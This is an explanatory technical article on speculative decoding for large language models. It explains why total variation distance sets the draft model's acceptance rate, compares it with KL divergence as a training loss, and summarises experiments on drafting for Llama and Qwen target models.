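A large language model normally produces one token per pass through its network, and it spends most of that time reading parameters from memory. Checking several proposed tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model Q therefore proposes a few tokens, and the large target model P checks them all in a single pass. The program handles each proposed token x in order:

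1. It accepts x with probability min(1, P(x)/Q(x)).
2. If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for x, with probabilities proportional to max(0, P(x) − Q(x)).
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token drawn from P.

If the target is P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for tea, coffee and cocoa, and the draft is Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the program always accepts tea and coffee, and accepts cocoa half the time. Only tea has a higher probability under P than under Q, so tea replaces every rejected cocoa. Cocoa falls from 20% of the tokens to 10%, tea rises from 50% to 60%, and the output follows P exactly.

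The same holds for any P and Q. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the program accepts it is

Q(x) × min(1, P(x)/Q(x)) = min(P(x), Q(x))

Summed over all tokens, this is 1 − TV, by the third form of total variation. So the acceptance rate is 1 − TV and the rejection rate is TV. The surpluses max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) also add up to TV, so x arrives as a replacement with probability

TV × max(0, P(x) − Q(x))/TV = max(0, P(x) − Q(x))

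Adding the two probabilities gives P(x).

The proposed token follows Q, the final token follows P, and they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between P and Q. This is the lowest probability possible for two tokens with these distributions, so for a single token, no rule that preserves the target's distribution can accept proposals more often.

*DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) credits the acceptance formula to a 2023 paper by Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues. If drafts can be as long as needed, the expected number of rejections over a whole text is the sum of the per-token total variations, averaged over texts from the target. That sum is often a poor bound on the total variation between whole texts, but in speculative decoding it is the quantity the developer wants to reduce.

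Pinsker's inequality guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 1 − √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence per token. When KL is 0.02 nats, the program accepts at least 90% of tokens.

### Two drafts that KL divergence ranks wrongly

Suppose the target gives three tokens the probabilities (0.79, 0.20, 0.01), and a developer has to choose between two drafts.

| Draft | KL | Acceptance rate | Pinsker's minimum | Tokens per pass |
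|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | infinite | 99% | none | 7.7 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.113 | 81% | 76% | 4.3 |

The last column assumes drafts of seven tokens and the same acceptance rate a at every position, so each pass of the target model yields (1 − a^8)/(1 − a) tokens on average. The second draft model has the lower KL divergence, but decoding with it is much slower.

Some draft models have a smaller vocabulary than the target model. To train them on KL divergence, developers have to remove the missing tokens from the target's distribution and rescale the rest, so the draft is trained to match a distribution that the target doesn't have. *LK Losses* points out that total variation needs no such change, because a token the draft can't produce adds nothing to the overlap between the two distributions.

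The two criteria lead to the same draft model if it can match the target perfectly. But draft models typically have only 1% to 5% as many parameters as the target, so they can't match it exactly. *LK Losses* illustrates this by fitting one bell curve to a mixture of several. The curve with the lowest KL(P‖Q) overlaps the mixture by 50.2%, and the one with the lowest KL(Q‖P) by 50.8%. Minimizing total variation raises the overlap, which would be the acceptance rate, to 60.2%.

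Total variation matters less under greedy decoding, where each model chooses its most likely token and the program accepts the draft's choice if it matches the target's. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to prove that the choices match whenever the gap between the target's two highest probabilities exceeds √(2 KL). If the draft chooses a different token, its errors in the probabilities of that token and the target's choice must add up to at least the gap. The total variation is then at least half the gap, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least half the square of the gap.

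In the example, the gap is 0.59, so any draft with a divergence below 0.174 is safe. The exact threshold is 0.188, the divergence of a draft that gives both tokens the same probability. Both drafts in the table rank the tokens correctly, so greedy decoding would accept every proposal from either.

### Why total variation is hard to minimize

A network assigns each token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss. The gradient lists how much the loss would change per unit change in each score. Its size here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

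Let b be the total probability that the draft gives to the tokens it underrates, those with Q(x) below P(x). Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, derives the size of the gradient for each loss:

- for KL divergence, 2 TV
- for total variation, 2b(1 − b)

The gradient of the KL divergence is largest when the draft is most wrong, but the gradient of total variation vanishes when b is close to zero, which can happen when the draft is completely wrong. Suppose an untrained draft spreads its probability evenly over the Qwen models' 151,643 tokens, while the target is certain of one of them. The gradient of the KL divergence then has a size of about 2, and that of total variation about 0.000013.

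Log loss depends on the relative change in a token's probability, while total variation depends on the absolute change. Raising the correct token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand lowers the log loss by 2.3 nats but the total variation by only 0.000009. Missing an outcome adds at most that outcome's probability to the total variation. This makes total variation robust to noise, but it also means that a draft model lowers its loss very little by starting to cover an outcome it had missed.

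A trained draft can have the same problem if it is confident in the wrong token. If the target gives tea a probability of 0.9 and the draft gives it 0.001, the gradient of total variation has size 0.002, compared with 0.5 at a position where the draft gives half its probability to the tokens it underrates.

*LK Losses* used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales gradients according to their recent size, so small gradients alone don't necessarily stop learning. Positions where the draft is partly right also contribute more to the gradient than those where it is badly wrong, and this imbalance is probably more harmful.

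Two losses in *LK Losses* address this. One is −log(1 − TV), whose gradient is that of total variation divided by the acceptance rate, so it is much larger when the draft is poor. The other is a mixture,

λ KL + (1 − λ) TV, with λ = e^(−3a)

where a is the current acceptance rate. It begins as almost pure KL divergence. At an acceptance rate of 50%, λ has fallen to 0.22, and at 90% it is 0.07.

### Experiments with draft models

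In early experiments, total variation was not the best loss in most settings. Zhou and colleagues trained a T5 model with 77 million parameters to draft for one with 3 billion. They compared KL(P‖Q), KL(Q‖P), total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far P and Q are from their average. Training the draft model made decoding 10% to 45% faster across several tasks. On school mathematics problems, KL(P‖Q) did best with greedy decoding and KL(Q‖P) with ordinary sampling. The researchers recommended choosing the loss by trial for each task.

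*Direct Alignment of Draft Model for Speculative Decoding with Chat-Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2024) reported that a modified total variation loss, based on an idea from reinforcement learning, beat both KL divergence and plain total variation.

Experiments in 2026 used larger targets and distinguished between drafts trained from scratch and drafts that were already trained. The next table shows the average number of tokens generated per pass of the target with ordinary sampling, including the token that the target always supplies.

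| Experiment | KL | TV | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LK Losses*: Llama-3.1-8B, EAGLE-3 draft from scratch | 3.86 | 3.01 | 4.01 |
| Sharma: Qwen3-8B, DSpark draft from scratch | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| Sharma: Qwen3-8B, trained DSpark draft | 4.14 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Sharma: Qwen3-8B, trained EAGLE-3 draft | 3.59 | 3.88 | 3.85 |

EAGLE-3 and DSpark are small networks that use the target's internal activations to predict its next tokens. Sharma's mixture is always 90% total variation and 10% KL divergence.

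If the draft is already trained, total variation clearly beats KL divergence, and adding some KL divergence doesn't help. With the DSpark draft, training on total variation made generation 2.90 times as fast as with the target alone, compared with 2.70 times for KL divergence. When the draft is trained from scratch, a mixture of the two is best in both papers, but pure total variation was 22% worse than KL divergence in *LK Losses* and 3% better in Sharma's test. The drafts, learning rates and training data all differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

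*LK Losses* compared its mixture with KL divergence on six target models with 8 billion to 685 billion parameters. The mixture yielded 3.5% to 8.2% more tokens per pass with ordinary sampling but only 0.5% to 1.8% more with greedy decoding, for which total variation is not the right measure.

In *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast using ordinary small language models as drafts. Their loss multiplies the acceptance rates of successive tokens to estimate how many the program will accept before its first rejection. For single-sequence drafts at the models' normal sampling temperature, training on this loss raised the number of accepted tokens by 5% to 12% compared with training on KL divergence, across four pairs of models. With greedy decoding, it made almost no difference.

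The gain seems to come from total variation rather than from multiplying the rates. Xia and colleagues didn't test total variation alone, but Sharma found that it beat their loss by 0.6% on a trained draft and 2.0% from scratch. Optimizing the exact expected number of accepted tokens did worse than either, falling 9.5% below plain total variation from scratch. A late token counts only if the program accepts all the earlier ones, so later positions receive almost no training signal while the draft is poor. *Variational Speculative Decoding* (2026) also trains drafts for the acceptance of whole sequences, but derives its method differently.

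### What training on KL divergence changes

Sharma also sorted token positions by the entropy of the target's prediction. These are the results for trained drafts of Qwen3-14B:

| Target's entropy (nats) | Share of positions | Acceptance, KL-trained | Acceptance, TV-trained | KL, KL-trained | KL, TV-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 47.6% | 81.9% | 87.7% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10.9% | 56.9% | 63.1% | 1.16 | 2.06 |
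| 1 to 2 | 13.0% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 1.51 | 2.95 |
| above 3 | 0.1% | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.47 | 4.75 |

In the first row, Pinsker's inequality guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 52% for the KL-trained draft and at least 37% for the TV-trained draft, but the TV-trained draft does better. In the third row, the inequality guarantees nothing for the TV-trained draft, but the program accepts 46% of its tokens.

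Where the target is nearly certain, the KL-trained draft's predictions have an entropy of 0.64 nats, compared with 0.16 for the TV-trained draft. Because KL penalizes missing a rare token, the KL-trained draft spreads some probability over many tokens, and the program will probably reject these tokens when the draft proposes them.

Where the target is uncertain, the KL-trained draft has lower total variation than the draft trained to minimize it. Although a small network may have to do worse on hard positions to do well on easy ones, Sharma found a way to improve the hard positions while making the easy ones barely worse. This suggests that training on total variation had missed a better solution.

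The method, TVP, uses a family of losses with a parameter β between 0 and 1:

D_β = (1/β) Σ P(x) [1 − min(1, Q(x)/P(x))^β]

At β = 1, D_β is total variation (TV). As β approaches 0, it approaches the sum of the positive terms of the KL divergence. For the three-word example, that sum is 0.109, compared with a KL divergence of 0.040 and a TV of 0.1. D_β lies between TV and TV/β, so for a fixed positive β it can't be large when TV is very small, whereas KL divergence can.

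The gradient weights each token the draft underrates by P(x)^(1−β) Q(x)^β. For a token with probability 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the draft, the weight is 0.1 at β = 0, 0.01 at β = ½ and 0.001 at β = 1. TVP raises β steadily from 0 to 1, so training first improves the draft's coverage of the target's tokens and then its acceptance rate.

This produced 1.5% more tokens per pass than total variation when training started from the trained Qwen3-8B draft, and 4.2% more when it started from scratch. The order matters, because lowering β from 1 to 0 instead was 8.3% worse. Keeping β at 0 throughout was 6.7% worse than total variation, close to the result for KL divergence.

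### When nobody knows P

None of these losses works for human text, because they require P(x), which is unknown. Log loss avoids this problem because it averages, over real examples, a score that depends only on the model and the observed word. Total variation can't be written as an average of any such score.

Treating the observed word as the only possible one is a shortcut that trains the model to always predict the most common word. The total variation is then 1 − Q(x), which averages 1 − Σ P(x)Q(x) over the data. This average is lowest when Q puts all its probability on the most common word. In the three-word example, the model would always predict tea, and its total variation from the writers would be 0.4.

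In 2023, Ji and colleagues introduced TaiLr, a method for training text generators. According to Sharma, it interpolates between maximum likelihood and total variation to balance the bias and variance of such estimates.

Total variation is the largest advantage any distinguisher can have, so a developer can also train one network to tell real texts from generated ones while training the model to generate texts that the network misclassifies. Generative adversarial networks work this way. But the measured advantage is only a lower bound on total variation, so the model may still be far from the data if the distinguisher is weak.

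The gradient problem is also worse for whole texts, where total variation is often close to 1. A good distinguisher may then reject everything the model writes. If every sample gets the same score, the scores can't be used to tell which kinds of text the model should produce more often. Log loss avoids this because its examples come from the data rather than from the model.

Kang and Hashimoto wrote in 2020, citing a 2018 study by Caccia and colleagues, that methods of this kind had yet to match even simple models trained on log loss. Their own test of the approach also went poorly, so they kept log loss and truncated it.
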